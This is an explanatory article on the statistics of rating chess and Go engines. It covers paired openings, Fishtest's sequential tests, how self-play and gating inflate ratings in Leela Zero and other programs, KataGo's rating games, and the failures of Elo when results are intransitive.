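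But the games were not independent, because the engines played each biased opening from both sides. In games 27 and 28, they played the same sideline of the Sicilian Defence and White won both times, so each engine won once (My TCEC Experience, *Season 28 superfinal games 21-30*, 2025). The calculation above treats these two wins as large swings of luck, although they cancelled out.

Counting each game pair as one result removes this error. My TCEC Experience's account of the match gives these totals for Stockfish:

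| Points in the pair | 2 | 1½ | 1 | ½ | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 1 | 18 | 26 | 5 | 0 |

Stockfish averaged 1.15 points per pair, and the variance is

(1 × 0.85² + 18 × 0.35² + 26 × 0.15² + 5 × 0.65²) / 50 = 0.1125

The standard error of the average is the square root of 0.1125/50, which is 0.047 points per pair or 0.024 per game. The 95 percent interval now runs from 52.9 to 62.1 percent, or from 20 to 86 Elo points. The estimate is still 52.5 Elo points, but the interval is about a third narrower. Without pairing, TCEC would have needed about 240 games to reach the same precision.

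Treating each decisive result as a fair coin toss gives the same impression. If the engines were equal, Stockfish would win at least 36 of 57 decisive games about one time in 30, but at least 19 of 24 decisive pairs only about one time in 300.

Pairing reduces the variance much less when the openings are balanced, because the opening then decides few games. Laskos (2019) found in *Fixed nodes games and the pentanomial model* that pairing cut the variance by 12 percent with an ordinary set of short openings and by 9 percent with the most balanced ones. In the Season 28 final, pairing cut it by 59 percent.

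Standard rating programs do not make this correction. Van den Bergh noted in the CCRL thread that, for a match between two engines with such openings, BayesElo gives the right rating gap but too large an error bar. Ordo has the same problem. *Pentanomial Ordo* presents a separate script that fixes it by estimating the error from random samples of the game pairs the engines played.

### Sequential tests of changes to Stockfish

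Stockfish's developers have to measure much smaller differences, because most proposed changes are worth at most one or two Elo points. If half the games are draws and the games are independent, measuring a gap to within one point takes about 230,000 games. The developers test changes on Fishtest, which spreads the games over volunteers' computers, and these tests should reject bad changes after as few games as possible.

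Fishtest therefore uses a sequential probability ratio test instead of fixing the number of games in advance. The test compares two hypotheses after each batch of results. Under H0, the change is worth some low value, often zero, and under H1 a slightly higher one. The test tracks the log-likelihood ratio (LLR), the natural logarithm of how many times likelier the results are under H1 than under H0.

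In a game without draws, the new version might win 50 percent of the time under H0 and 51 percent under H1. A win is then 0.51/0.50 times as likely under H1, so it raises the LLR by 0.0198. A loss lowers it by 0.0202. The test stops when the LLR reaches 2.94 or −2.94. These bounds are plus and minus the natural logarithm of 0.95/0.05, which is 19, and they limit each kind of error to about 5 percent. At the upper bound, the results are 19 times as likely under H1 as under H0, and the change passes.

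If testers checked an ordinary 95 percent interval after every batch of games and stopped at the first favourable result, many worthless changes would pass. The bounds of a sequential test account for this repeated checking. But stopping at a favourable moment still tends to exaggerate the gain, so Fishtest estimates it with a separate formula.

According to Stockfish's *Statistical Methods and Algorithms in Fishtest*, Fishtest counts results by game pairs, with the same five outcomes as in the table for the Season 28 final. Each hypothesis fixes only the average score, not how often each outcome occurs, so Fishtest uses the frequencies that best fit the results under that hypothesis. Earlier versions of such tests used BayesElo's draw model. In *The SPRT without draw model, elo model or whatever*, Van den Bergh called this approach, which he had suggested himself, "ridiculously circuitous"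 because the test can use the observed results directly.

Fishtest expresses the two hypotheses in normalized Elo, which is the score minus one half, divided by the standard deviation per game estimated from the pairs, and multiplied by 347. Dividing by the standard deviation accounts for the fact that five extra points in a hundred games are stronger evidence when results vary less. The expected length of a test then depends only on the hypotheses, not on the draw rate or the openings. Stockfish's lead of 52.5 ordinary Elo points in Season 28 equals about 110 normalized points.

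For example, a change by Ryan Hirsch from February 2026 let Stockfish skip more of its search in certain positions. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260228-1058* (2026) gives the results of the first test, at a short time limit, with H0 at 0 and H1 at 2 normalized points. The test ended after 89,472 games, of which the new version won 23,291 and lost 22,895. The five possible scores for a pair of games, from zero points to two, occurred 317, 10,389, 22,942, 10,757 and 331 times.

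The new version scored 50.22 percent, a gain of about 1.5 ordinary Elo points. The standard deviation per game, from the pairs, was 0.258. For gaps this small, a simple approximation gives the LLR:

LLR ≈ n × (t₁ − t₀) × (t − (t₀ + t₁)/2)

Here n is the number of games, and t is the normalized lead before multiplying by 347. The observed t was 0.00859, compared with 0 under H0 and 0.00576 under H1. The formula gives 2.94, the value at which the test stopped. Without pairing, the variance would have been almost twice as large, and equally strong evidence would have required almost twice as many games.

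Hirsch's change then had to pass a second test at a longer time limit, with hypotheses of 0.5 and 2.5 points. This took another 95,880 games, so Fishtest played a total of 185,352 games to accept an improvement of about 1.5 points. The second test also reduces false positives, because a change with no effect passes the first test about one time in 20 but passes both less than one time in 400.

Larger gains need far fewer games. *Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, a guide for developers of less advanced engines, gives an example in which a change that gained about 14 points passed after 4,186 games. Tests take longest when the true gain is about halfway between the hypotheses. In August 2026, a Stockfish change that fetches some data from memory earlier needed 480,448 games to pass, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260810-1301* (2026). Its measured gain was about 0.7 ordinary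 points, or 1.4 normalized points. Van den Bergh showed in *SPRT and narrowing of (elo1 - elo0) difference* that halving the distance between the hypotheses also makes a test about four times as long.

A version can also pass without being stronger, because developers who simplify the code only want to know that they have not lost much strength. One simplification from February 2026 passed its short test after 517,472 games, with 133,271 wins and 133,575 losses. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260208-1422* (2026) lists the test's two hypotheses as −1.75 and 0.25 normalized points, and the result was much closer to the second.

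### Comparing two engines through a third

Fishtest plays the new version directly against the old one. Developers could instead play each version against a third engine and subtract one result from the other, but this is much less efficient.

Comparing two engines through a third engine, when all three are close in strength, takes four times as many games as a direct match for the same precision. Suppose engines A and B play n games against each other. The variance of the estimated gap between them is v/n, where v depends on how much single results vary. If A and B instead each play n/2 games against engine C, each estimated gap to C has a variance of v/(n/2), or 2v/n. The gap between A and B is the difference between these two estimates. Their errors are independent, so the variances add up to 4v/n. This is four times the variance of the direct match, so the error bar is twice as wide.

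If Stockfish and Leela had each played 50 games against a third engine under the conditions of the Season 28 final, the error bar would have been about 66 points either way instead of 33, and a lead of 52 points would have been compatible with equality. In the thread that Shawul started, Kai Laskos pointed out that the increase in error is smaller when earlier versions have already played the third engine. If A has already played n games against C, and B plays n new ones, the variance is only 2v/n.

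A rating list can still use indirect comparisons efficiently, because each game helps to place many engines. Suppose ten engines all play one another 30 times, CCRL's standard number. Engines A and B have 30 direct games, and each of the eight other engines links them through two 30-game matches, which together are worth 15 direct games. The rating gap between A and B is therefore measured as precisely as it would be by 30 + 8 × 15 = 150 direct games. The same is true of all 45 gaps, so the tournament's 1,350 games give the same precision as 6,750 games played in separate matches. This calculation assumes that gaps add up exactly from one engine to the next.

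The error bars on a rating list also depend on what the software holds fixed. BayesElo offers four methods. The fastest treats the opponents' ratings as exactly right, and a slower one, called "covariance", allows for their errors. CCRL had been using a third method, which gave EasyPeasy, a weak engine with 381 games, a margin of more than 780 points either way. CCRL switched to "covariance" in January 2024, and the margins became plausible again. *Ordo 1.0.9 (new features for testers)* lists options for calculating errors relative to either the anchor, which has no error of its own, or the pool average.

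To compare two engines on a list, a reader has to combine their error margins. On CCRL's Blitz list, Stockfish 17.1 led Torch by 7 points, with margins of 10 and 14 points on the two ratings. If the two errors are roughly independent, the margin for the gap is the square root of 10² + 14², or about 17 points. This is larger than the 7-point lead, so the list doesn't show which engine is stronger.

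### What the error bar leaves out

An error bar shows only how much the result might change by luck if the same engines played again under the same conditions. More games shrink the error bar, but they don't remove any bias caused by those conditions.

Software faults can affect a rating. Leela lost game 26 of the Season 28 final on time in a nearly level position, as well as game 43. If both games had been draws, Stockfish's lead would have been about 45 points instead of 52.5. These losses should count if the rating is meant to measure how reliably the whole program wins games, but not if it is meant to measure only how well Leela plays chess.

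Thinking time can also change the result. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251101-1002* (2025) records a change that passed its test at a short time limit, with 34,960 wins and 34,471 losses, then failed at a longer one, with 19,423 wins and 19,519 losses. Luck may explain some of the difference, but more games at the short limit would not have shown how the change performs at the long one.

In TCEC Season 28, Stockfish led Leela by between 20 and 86 points. On Schröder's list four months later, a newer Stockfish was about 19 points behind Leela, with error margins of 3 and 7.5 points on the two ratings. Luck is unlikely to explain such a large difference between the two results. The versions, openings and time limits differed, and Schröder gave Stockfish much weaker hardware relative to Leela's than TCEC did.

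Error bars also don't account for the choice of rating model. When CCRL recalculated its ratings in January 2024, Vanthoor's engine dropped about 120 points even though its games hadn't changed, while the error margins for the leading engines on the Blitz list are only 10 to 14 points.

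## Why ratings from self-play run too high

DeepMind rated AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 in 2017. The following summer, Leela Zero, a free Go engine that volunteers trained by a similar method, reached 12,000 on its own project's scale. KataGo's networks have since passed 13,000. These three ratings come from separate pools, so they can't be compared directly. If they were on one scale, the best KataGo network would score about a hundred billion billion points for every point AlphaGo Zero scored.

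Some of the difference between DeepMind's ratings and those of Leela Zero and KataGo comes from where each scale puts zero. Leela Zero and KataGo give random play a rating of zero, while DeepMind tied its scale to programs and people that already had ratings. In *KataGo Distributed Training and new networks*, KataGo's developer, lightvector, calls the choice of zero arbitrary. It doesn't affect the gaps between ratings on the same scale.

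The rating gaps between versions of a program can also be too large. Leela Zero's ratings came only from games between its own versions. Such self-play ratings are prone to inflation, meaning that they show larger gaps between versions than games against a wider set of opponents do.

To limit this problem, DeepMind included the results of the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol when it calculated AlphaGo Zero's rating, because AlphaGo's ratings would otherwise have been unrealistically high. It also fixed the ratings of the version that beat Fan and of three older Go programs at values from an earlier tournament. These measures constrain the lower part of the scale more than the top. AlphaGo Zero's lead of 327 points over Master still rests only on games between programs, and Master had nearly the same algorithm and network design.

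### A network that gained 882 points without changing

Leela Zero's testers had an outside opponent that never changed, a network called ELF v0 from Facebook's AI researchers. After each match they converted the score into a rating gap and added it to Leela Zero's own rating to get a rating for ELF. A forum member who writes as Uberdude collected the results in the thread that chut started, *What is the Elo scale used by Leela Zero?* These are five of them, from 2018:

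| Date | Leela Zero's rating | ELF's score against it | Rating implied for ELF | ELF's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 May | 10,730 | 93% | 11,198 | 468 |
| 20 May | 11,185 | 90% | 11,560 | 375 |
| 29 July | 11,806 | 72.5% | 11,974 | 168 |
| 30 July | 11,844 | 79.5% | 12,080 | 236 |
| 25 August | 12,236 | 69.7% | 12,382 | 146 |

Between 4 May and 30 July, ELF's rating rose by 882 points although the network had not changed. Under the Elo formula, a gap that large implies that ELF would score more than 99 percent against an identical copy of itself. Over the same period, Leela Zero's rating rose by 1,114 points, but its deficit against ELF shrank by only 232. Uberdude concluded that Leela Zero's ratings were inflated about fivefold at this stage of training. Between 4 May and 25 August, Leela Zero's rating rose by 1,506 points and its deficit shrank by 322, which gives nearly the same factor.

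Inflation can also put two networks in the wrong order. The network that played on 30 July was a new, larger design. It was 38 points above the previous day's network on Leela Zero's scale but did 68 points worse against ELF.

ELF is only one opponent, and it may have been unusually good at exploiting Leela Zero's mistakes. Other opponents might have given a factor of three or eight. The forum members also disagreed about the cause. Bill Spight thought successive versions kept the same weaknesses, while another member, moha, thought most of the inflation was luck accumulated by the networks that won promotion.

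### Opponents with the same blind spots

To illustrate Spight's explanation, suppose that outside opponents steer three games in ten into a kind of position that a program badly misplays. The program loses all of these games and scores 50 percent in the rest, for a total of 35 percent. A new version scores 60 percent in the ordinary games but still loses the others, so its total rises to 42 percent, a gain of 51 rating points against outsiders. When the new version plays the old one, neither steers toward the bad positions, so every game is ordinary and the new version scores 60 percent, a gain of 70 points.

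Testers can detect this inflation by playing each version against unrelated engines as well as other versions of itself. Leela Chess Zero, the chess counterpart of Leela Zero, had a self-play rating based on a quick match after each round of training, on a scale that started at zero. The project's *Lc0 training* (2018) calls this rating a crude but fast estimate and tells readers to ignore its short-term changes. For a better estimate, volunteers played selected networks against engines with known CCRL ratings.

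AlwaysHasIt, in *Leela Chess Zero Rating List (CCRL Estimate)*, listed the two kinds of rating side by side. Here are three networks from one training run:

| Network | Self-play rating | Estimated CCRL rating |
|---|---|---|
| 41350 | 3028 | 3418 |
| 42000 | 3154 | 3487 |
| 42700 | 3275 | 3492 |

Over the whole stretch, the self-play rating rose by 247 points and the CCRL estimate by 74. Nearly all of the CCRL gain came in the first half. From network 42000 to network 42700, the self-play rating rose by 121 points and the CCRL estimate by only 5, with an error of about 20 points between networks. Network 42700 also had the highest CCRL estimate of all the pure Leela networks listed, and the top entry on any list has usually had some good luck. The true gain against outside opponents may therefore have been less than 74 points.

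Selection by match results can't explain this difference, because Leela Chess Zero described a training cycle that used every new network, whether or not it had beaten the last one. Thinking time may explain part of it. The self-play matches allowed 800 playouts (steps of search) per move. The volunteer's one-minute games on a graphics card probably allowed more, and more search tends to narrow the gaps between chess engines.

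The FAQ on the Leela Chess Zero site warns that self-play tends to exaggerate gains compared with games against other engines. It recommends using the self-play rating only as a sign of a training run's health. The rating can mislead even for that purpose. In 2018 it fell a long way between networks 21600 and 21900, while estimates from games against other engines rose or stayed level.

### Improvements that only beat the predecessor

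A new version can also learn to exploit mistakes specific to the old version. If the old version defends badly against a certain attack, the new one can win many self-play games by learning that attack. Other engines may defend well against it, so the same attack would gain little against them, or even lose points if it is unsound.

The developer of the chess engine Andscacs spent a month testing every change against both his previous version and Stockfish. He reported in CRoberson's thread *Issue with self play testing* that a change was often good against one and bad against the other. Blind spots shared by both versions would, on their own, make a gain smaller against other engines but not turn it into a loss. His results look more like adaptation to one opponent, but he didn't say how many games he played, and the measured effect of a small change often switches sign by chance.

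Self-play ratings can also mislead researchers who compare different ways of training. In *Analysis of Hyper-Parameters for Small Games*, Wang, Emmerich and colleagues (2020) compared four training goals for networks that played small versions of Othello, Connect Four and Gobang, a game in which players try to place four stones in a row. One goal rewarded a network only for predicting the winner from a position, and another only for predicting the move that a search would choose. The other two combined the errors from both predictions, one by adding them and the other by multiplying them.

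Wang and colleagues trained eight networks for each goal and calculated ratings during training. They then entered the 32 finished networks and a random player in a tournament where each pair played 20 times. For Gobang, the networks trained to predict the winner had the highest ratings during training, but those trained to predict moves did best in the tournament. Wang and colleagues concluded that training ratings are biased and differ greatly from tournament ratings, and they recommended comparing finished networks by tournament.

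This experiment measures inflation less directly than the ELF matches do. Networks from different training runs had never played each other, so their training ratings came from separate pools and could not have been safely compared even if every rating gap within each pool had been accurate. The ratings were still useful for checking whether a single run was making progress, and they sometimes revealed problems that the training error did not. In the smaller version of Connect Four, the networks' ratings got worse while their prediction errors fell.

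### How gating turns luck into rating points

Many training programs use gating, which means they accept a new version only if it beats the current best by a set margin. In AlphaGo Zero's training, a new candidate played 400 games against the current best every 1,000 training steps. If the candidate won more than 55 percent of them, it became the new best and generated the next training games.

Suppose a candidate is exactly as strong as the current best. It should win 200 of the 400 games on average, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 10 games. The gate is 220 wins, two standard deviations above that average. The candidate's chance of passing is 2.6 percent if 220 wins are enough and 2.0 percent if it needs 221. A member of the Leela Zero thread, jlt, calculated the 2.6 percent figure as one chance in 39.

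A score of 55 percent corresponds to a lead of 35 Elo points. If the ratings come from the gate matches, a candidate that passes but is only as strong as its opponent gains at least 35 points too many, and 41 on average. Unlucky results don't offset this, because the program discards a candidate that scores 45 percent by chance without lowering any rating.

The same calculation for candidates that really are stronger gives these results:

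| True gain | Chance of passing the gate | Average gain credited after passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 41 |
| 10 | 8% | 43 |
| 20 | 20% | 45 |
| 50 | 81% | 56 |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 100 |

A gate of this kind exaggerates small gains most. A candidate that passes with a real gain of 10 points is credited with more than four times that, which is close to the inflation that Uberdude found. Gating could explain much of Leela Zero's inflation if its typical step was about 10 points, but little of it if the typical step was 50. If the rating gaps shrank to a fifth when each promoted network played new games against its predecessor, moha's explanation would be right. If the gaps persisted in those games but not against ELF, the networks' shared weaknesses would be the better explanation.

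The number of attempts matters as much as the chance of passing. AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run lasted 3.1 million steps, enough for about 3,100 candidates. If training had stalled and every candidate had been equal to the current best, about 70 would still have passed the gate by chance. Adding up the gate results would then have given a false gain of about 2,900 rating points. DeepMind avoided most of this error because it also played the versions against programs with fixed ratings.

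Short gate matches inflate ratings more. Wang and colleagues used 40 games and a threshold of 60 percent. Ignoring draws, a candidate equal in strength to its opponent passes that gate about 8 percent of the time, and its score then implies a lead of at least 70 rating points.

Stockfish's two-stage testing gives some evidence of the same effect. The forum thread *Stockfish* (2025) records a change from May 2025 that gained 3.4 Elo points over 31,648 games in its first test and 1.2 over 177,720 games in its second. The second test used a longer time limit, which may also have reduced the gain. But the first figure was likely to be too high anyway, because the developers retested the change only after it had done well. The second figure has some of the same bias, since the change had to pass that test too.

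A gate still helps protect against bad networks, and the bias disappears if testers rate the accepted version from new games. Developers can also drop the gate, as DeepMind did when it moved from AlphaGo Zero to AlphaZero.

### Adding up a long chain of small gaps

Without gating, luck no longer pushes the ratings upwards, but random errors still accumulate. If each of 100 new versions plays 400 games against the version before it, the standard error of each rating gap is 174/√(400 × 0.25), or 17.4 points. The errors are independent, so their variances add, and the standard error of the whole chain is √100 times as large, or 174 points. A 95 percent interval for the total progress therefore extends about 340 points either way, even though each step looks fairly precise.

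This error is as likely to lower the final rating as to raise it, so it is not inflation. Michel Van den Bergh made this point in the thread that Shawul started, and added that the variance eventually makes the chain useless as an absolute measure.

Shawul had run into the problem with his own chess networks. His training produced so many that he could play only 200 games between neighbours. One network beat the versions before and after it and got a very high rating. Later networks were stronger, but their ratings took a long time to catch up because they never played it. Another network was rated about −300, below a random player, but in a direct match it was at least 100 points stronger than random play. The chain between them had 50 to 80 links, which implies a standard error of roughly 200 points. The actual error was 400 points or more, so luck may not have been the only cause.

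For the same total number of games, longer steps reduce the error, because there are fewer match errors to add up and each is smaller. The chain of 100 versions uses 40,000 games. A tester could instead play only every tenth version against the one ten places earlier, with 4,000 games in each of the ten matches. If ten versions together gain 200 points, the standard error is about 6.4 points for each match and about 20 for the whole chain, compared with 174 with single-version steps. Much longer steps would make the matches too lopsided to measure well.

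Another solution is to give every version the same opponent. Next Chess Move, a site that tests new versions of Stockfish, plays each one 20,000 times against Stockfish 15 (NCM, *Dev Builds » 20260101-1453*, 2026). The error then doesn't grow with the number of versions in between. But the opponent is an older Stockfish, so this method doesn't correct for shared blind spots, and the games become less informative as the new versions get further ahead.

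Even with unlimited games, the sum of many small rating gaps can differ from the gap in a direct match. In an example from lightvector, one network is rated 1,150 points above another. The rating formula turns this into odds of 750 to 1, but nobody has measured those odds. The games show only that the first network beats some opponents by about 3 to 1, that these beat others by 3 to 1, and so on for six steps.

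### What the search-depth experiments measured

One of the oldest self-play experiments in computer chess, Thompson's 1982 experiment with Belle, gave an average gain of 246 rating points per ply from matches of only 20 games each. For a gain that large, 20 games leave an uncertainty of about 190 points either way. Heinz (2000), in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, reviewed this and six later experiments and found that none had enough games per match to measure the gains reliably.

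Ernst Heinz then ran a much larger experiment with Fritz 6, a leading commercial engine. He first checked the opening book by playing two identical copies against each other 2,500 times at a depth of eight plies, and White scored 51.4 percent. Then he played each depth against the next one down:

| Depths compared | Games | Draws | Gain from the extra ply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 5 | 3,000 | 31% | 159 |
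| 7 and 6 | 3,000 | 36% | 169 |
| 8 and 7 | 3,000 | 40% | 137 |
| 9 and 8 | 2,500 | 45% | 118 |
| 10 and 9 | 1,050 | 48% | 112 |
| 11 and 10 | 1,050 | 51% | 101 |
| 12 and 11 | 1,050 | 52% | 84 |

The gain from an extra ply fell by about half over this range. At high depths the deeper version won less and drew more than at low depths, but it still lost roughly one game in nine. Heinz showed with 95 percent confidence that the gains were smaller at the high depths than at the low ones.

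The seven gains add up to 880 points, and because Heinz played so many games, the standard error of the sum is only about 24 points. If gaps added up exactly, Fritz at 12 plies would score 99.4 percent against Fritz at 5. Heinz matched only neighbouring depths against each other, so his results can't confirm this. A match between depths 8 and 5 would have been a practical test. The gains between those depths add up to 465 points, and 3,000 games would have measured a gap of that size to within about 26 points.

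Heinz's experiment also doesn't show how much an extra ply is worth against other engines, and he described the size of rating differences in self-play as an unresolved question. An earlier experiment by Hans Berliner's team suggests that the value of an extra ply varies between programs. Their machine Hitech gained 195 points per ply, and Lotech, a version of it with less chess knowledge, gained 232, but the 16-game matches were too short to establish the difference.

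### Stockfish's gains on independent lists

Stockfish offers a modern comparison, because its developers publish gains over earlier releases and independent testers rate the same releases against other engines. In the developers' tests, Stockfish 17.1 gained up to 20 points over version 17, and Stockfish 18 gained up to 46 over version 17. By subtraction, version 18 should be about 26 points stronger than 17.1. These figures come from direct matches between releases, so neither a gate nor a long chain should have inflated them much, though shared blind spots could have.

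Torch, an engine from another team, can serve as a fixed reference. On CCRL's December list for Fischer random chess (CCRL, 2025), Stockfish 17.1 was 9 points below Torch v4. On the September 2026 version of the list, which Banks posted, Stockfish 18 was 12 points above Torch v4. Stockfish therefore gained 21 points relative to Torch, close to the 26 from its developers' own tests. But the four ratings have margins of 8 to 10 points each, and if their errors are independent, the gain could be from about 2 to 40 points. The comparison shows no sign of severe inflation but is too imprecise to rule it out. The chess variant, openings and time limits also differed from those in the developers' tests.

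The developers report up to 44 more points for Stockfish 19, which CCRL's testers had only begun to rate in September.

If an engine gains less on an independent list than in self-play, that does not prove that self-play exaggerated the gain. CCRL and CEGT use balanced openings. In *Why is CCRL Outdated when it comes to Stockfish?* (2024), the CCRL tester Graham Banks attributes the narrow gaps at the top of both lists to the many draws. Schröder has pointed out that lists with unusual openings, including his own, show more progress for Stockfish. He thinks such openings favour the way Stockfish searches.

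The choice of opponents affects ratings even when no engine plays other versions of itself. In *The Stockfish ELO problem* (Banks, 2022), John Kominek recalculated ratings from CCRL games for Stockfish 15 and Dragon 3.1, using only opponents that both had played. Stockfish won five of their 56 direct games and drew the rest, a lead of 31 points. In the ratings fitted to the whole pool, it led by only 4, because Dragon was better at beating weaker engines. The direct result has a margin of error of about 26 points, so luck may explain some of the difference. But a developer who tested only against the nearest rival would have seen a much larger lead than the pool ratings show.

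### When self-play misses a real gain

Self-play can also make a gain look too small. A new version of the chess engine Ares could recognise a certain kind of attack on the king, both to make such attacks and to defend against them. It beat the old version by 28 Elo points. CRoberson noticed that the old version never made these attacks, so the new version gained from attacking but had no chance to use its new defence. He thought the true gain might be twice as large.

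Another forum member, Evert, replied that other opponents may already be able to defend, which would make the attacking half of the improvement worth less against them. Self-play could therefore give too high or too low a figure for Ares, depending on how often other engines make such attacks and how well they defend against them. Nobody in the thread measured this. One contributor tests almost exclusively against eight other engines and changes the selection from time to time, which would reveal both effects but require many more games.

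As the example shows, self-play can't measure how well either version would solve a problem that neither creates for its opponent, no matter how many games they play.

### KataGo's rating games

KataGo's developers separate the games that train the networks from the games that rate them. By November 2026, volunteers had run more than 2.1 million rating games among 958 networks, so each network had played about 4,500 on average. Networks face opponents of different ages and sizes, and even very old networks still play new games. The software fits the ratings to all the results at once instead of adding up differences along a single chain of matches.

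This deals with several of the problems at once. Games between distant versions provide the longer steps that keep errors from accumulating. A network that is good only at beating its immediate predecessor also has to play other opponents, so it loses that advantage. The rating games are new and are played whether or not a network won its promotion match, so lucky results in promotion matches do not raise its rating.

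The absolute ratings can still change. Suppose that new games between two early, weak networks reduce the gap between them from 2,050 points to 2,000. As lightvector explains, every rating above that gap then falls by 50 points, although nobody has learned anything new about the current networks. He therefore advises people to apply the error bars only to comparisons between networks within about 300 points of each other.

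Choosing the highest-rated of many networks would bring back some of the selection bias. To name its strongest network, the site therefore subtracts two standard deviations from each rating and picks the highest result, so a new network with a few lucky games rarely comes first. Some luck still remains. One forum member noticed that the top network's rating fell from above 13,250 after about 2,000 games to 13,227 after 3,292.

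KataGo's site still warns that its ratings may be mildly inflated, because the networks play only other KataGo networks. The pool has become more varied in 2026. In March the developers added a network that an outside contributor had trained with a new method, and in August they added the first transformers, the type of neural network used in modern language models. But the contributor trained that network mostly on KataGo's public data. If a network trained on that data can't handle some kind of position, others trained on it may have the same weakness, and rating games among them would seldom expose it.

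## Checking whether one number can describe the players

Elo ratings can predict every match in a pool only if the results of different pairings are consistent with a single rating for each player. If they aren't, more games and better software cannot make the ratings accurate.

### Transitivity and additivity

Results are transitive if A beats C on average whenever A beats B and B beats C. They are additive if the rating gap between A and C also equals the A to B gap plus the B to C gap. Suppose three players have met many times, with these scores:

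| Results | A against B | B against C | A against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 64% | 64% | 76% |
| Transitive but not additive | 64% | 64% | 55% |
| Not transitive | 64% | 64% | 36% |

In every row, A leads B by 100 Elo points and B leads C by 100. In the first row A also leads C by 200, so one rating per player reproduces all the results. In the second row A leads C by only 35. The best-fitting ratings place A 45 points above B and B 45 points above C. They predict that A scores 56 percent against B, B scores 56 percent against C, and A scores 63 percent against C. Each prediction is off by about 8 percentage points. In the third row C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. All three players score 50 percent overall and get the same rating, which predicts an even score in every match.

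*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives the exact condition for a pool of any size. Elo ratings can reproduce the whole table of results if and only if, for every three players, the gaps from A to B, B to C and C back to A add up to zero. In the table above they add up to 0, 165 and 300 points.

Without additivity, a rating list can put players in the wrong order even when there is no cycle. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of Elo*, describe a game in which the first player narrowly beats both others and the second beats the third heavily. If the first player scores 55 percent in both matches and the second scores 95 percent against the third, the second player scores more points in total. Elo then rates the second player 77 points above the first and predicts that the second will score 61 percent against the first, although the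 true score is 45 percent. The CCRL games of Stockfish 15 and Dragon 3.1 are a mild example, because Dragon made up most of its deficit by beating weaker engines more heavily.

The ratings also depend on who plays whom. In the second row of the table, if A and C never meet, A's fitted rating is 200 points above C's. If B and C never meet, A is only 35 points above C, and B falls below C despite being the better player. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*, proved that whenever results are not additive, at least two schedules of games lead to different final ratings, however many games the players play. They also proved that any single schedule that connects all the players leads to just one set of final ratings, so a list can look stable even though its gaps depend on the schedule.

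### Predicting every pairing

To check for these failures, a tester can fit ratings to all the games, use them to predict the score of every pairing, and subtract the predictions from the actual scores. Luck causes some of these differences, or residuals, and the standard error of each match score indicates how large they are likely to be. If ten engines all play one another, about two of the 45 residuals should exceed two standard errors by luck alone. If many more do, or if a few are far larger, one number per engine is not enough to describe the results.

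Rating lists seldom have enough games per pairing for a precise test. At CCRL's standard of 30 games, the sum of the three gaps around a triangle of equal engines has a standard error of up to 110 points, so chance alone can move the sum 200 points from zero. Reducing the margin of error to 50 points takes about 560 games per pairing, or about 280 if half the games are draws.

Short matches can also produce cycles by luck. If three equal players each play one decisive match against each of the others, the results form a cycle one time in four. *Who is a Better Player* (2025) reports many cycles among language models in board games other than chess, but each pairing was a best-of-three match, so the results are weak evidence of real cycles.

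Larger matches give clearer results. *CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026) tested chess-playing neural networks, most of which choose their moves without searching ahead and play far below the top engines. Badanin first rated them only by their games against a version of Stockfish that makes deliberate mistakes to hold its rating at 2000. Player-Base was rated 1890, below Otter at 2021 and ChessLFM with search at 2001. These ratings predict that Player-Base would score 32 percent against Otter and 35 percent against ChessLFM, but in matches of 1,000 games it scored 56 and 57.5 percent.

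Badanin then fitted one rating per player to all 64,746 games among 20 players. The new ratings predict those two matches to within about 2 percentage points, but they fit the games against Stockfish worse. Player-Base's new rating of 2006 predicts a score of 51 percent against Stockfish, but it actually scored about 35 percent. Over 1,000 games, that gap is about ten standard errors. Badanin concludes that the error bars are too narrow and that the ranking is more reliable than the ratings.

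### The 450-point drop of Crazy Stone

The Computer Go Server (CGOS) lets Go programs play one another over the internet and keeps an all-time rating list. Yamashita (2021), who maintains the server, shared its code in *CGOS source on github*. Rémi Coulom, who wrote BayesElo and the Go program Crazy Stone, had connected a version called CrazyStone-57. He replied to Yamashita that he expected it to be stronger than his old CrazyStone-18.04 but to get a much lower rating.

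Three days later CrazyStone-57 was rated 3618 and the older CrazyStone-18.04 was rated 4065. A gap of 447 points implies that the older version would score 93 percent against the newer one. Coulom found that both used the same neural network on the same hardware. Some software details and the time management may have changed, but he thought the two were almost identical in strength, with the newer one perhaps slightly stronger. He concluded that the ratings had drifted by about 450 points in three years.

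Coulom asked Yamashita to recalculate the list with both versions under one name, which would tie the old games to the new ones. The merged program was rated 3778. Zen, a leading program from the earlier period, fell only 31 points, from 3999 to 3968. If the only problem had been a missing link between the two periods, the merger should have lowered the old programs' ratings far more. Coulom felt that the merger "did not fix anything" and advised leaving the official ratings alone, because the Elo model fitted these results too badly for an easy repair.

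Yamashita's explanation for the drift was that most of the older Monte Carlo programs, which judge a position by playing out many random games from it, had left the server. They used to beat GNU Go, a much weaker program, and lose to the neural-network programs. If the neural-network programs scored 95 percent against the Monte Carlo programs, and those scored 95 percent against GNU Go, each gap would be about 512 points. The neural-network programs would then be rated 1,023 points above GNU Go and should lose about one game in 360 to it. If they actually lose one in 50, the direct games imply a gap of only 676 points. Without the programs in between, a newcomer's rating depends more on such direct games and comes out hundreds of points lower. Yamashita added that the server had seen three generations of programs, led by Zen, Leela Zero and KataGo, and that Zen and Leela Zero had played few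 games against each other.

David Wu (lightvector), who develops KataGo, pointed to weaknesses that affect only some pairings. One concerns ladders, in which one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board with repeated threats to capture it. Whether the chase succeeds can depend on a single stone in the far corner. Networks trained purely by self-play, such as Leela Zero's, predict this poorly. A search of tens of thousands of playouts usually corrects the mistake, but many programs on CGOS used 200 or 800. Coulom noticed that a Crazy Stone limited to 15 playouts per move had beaten a strong Leela Zero twice, both times through nearly the same ladder. Go programs rated far above any person have also lost to much weaker opponents who targeted a blind spot, so a rating describes average results against a pool, not the worst case.

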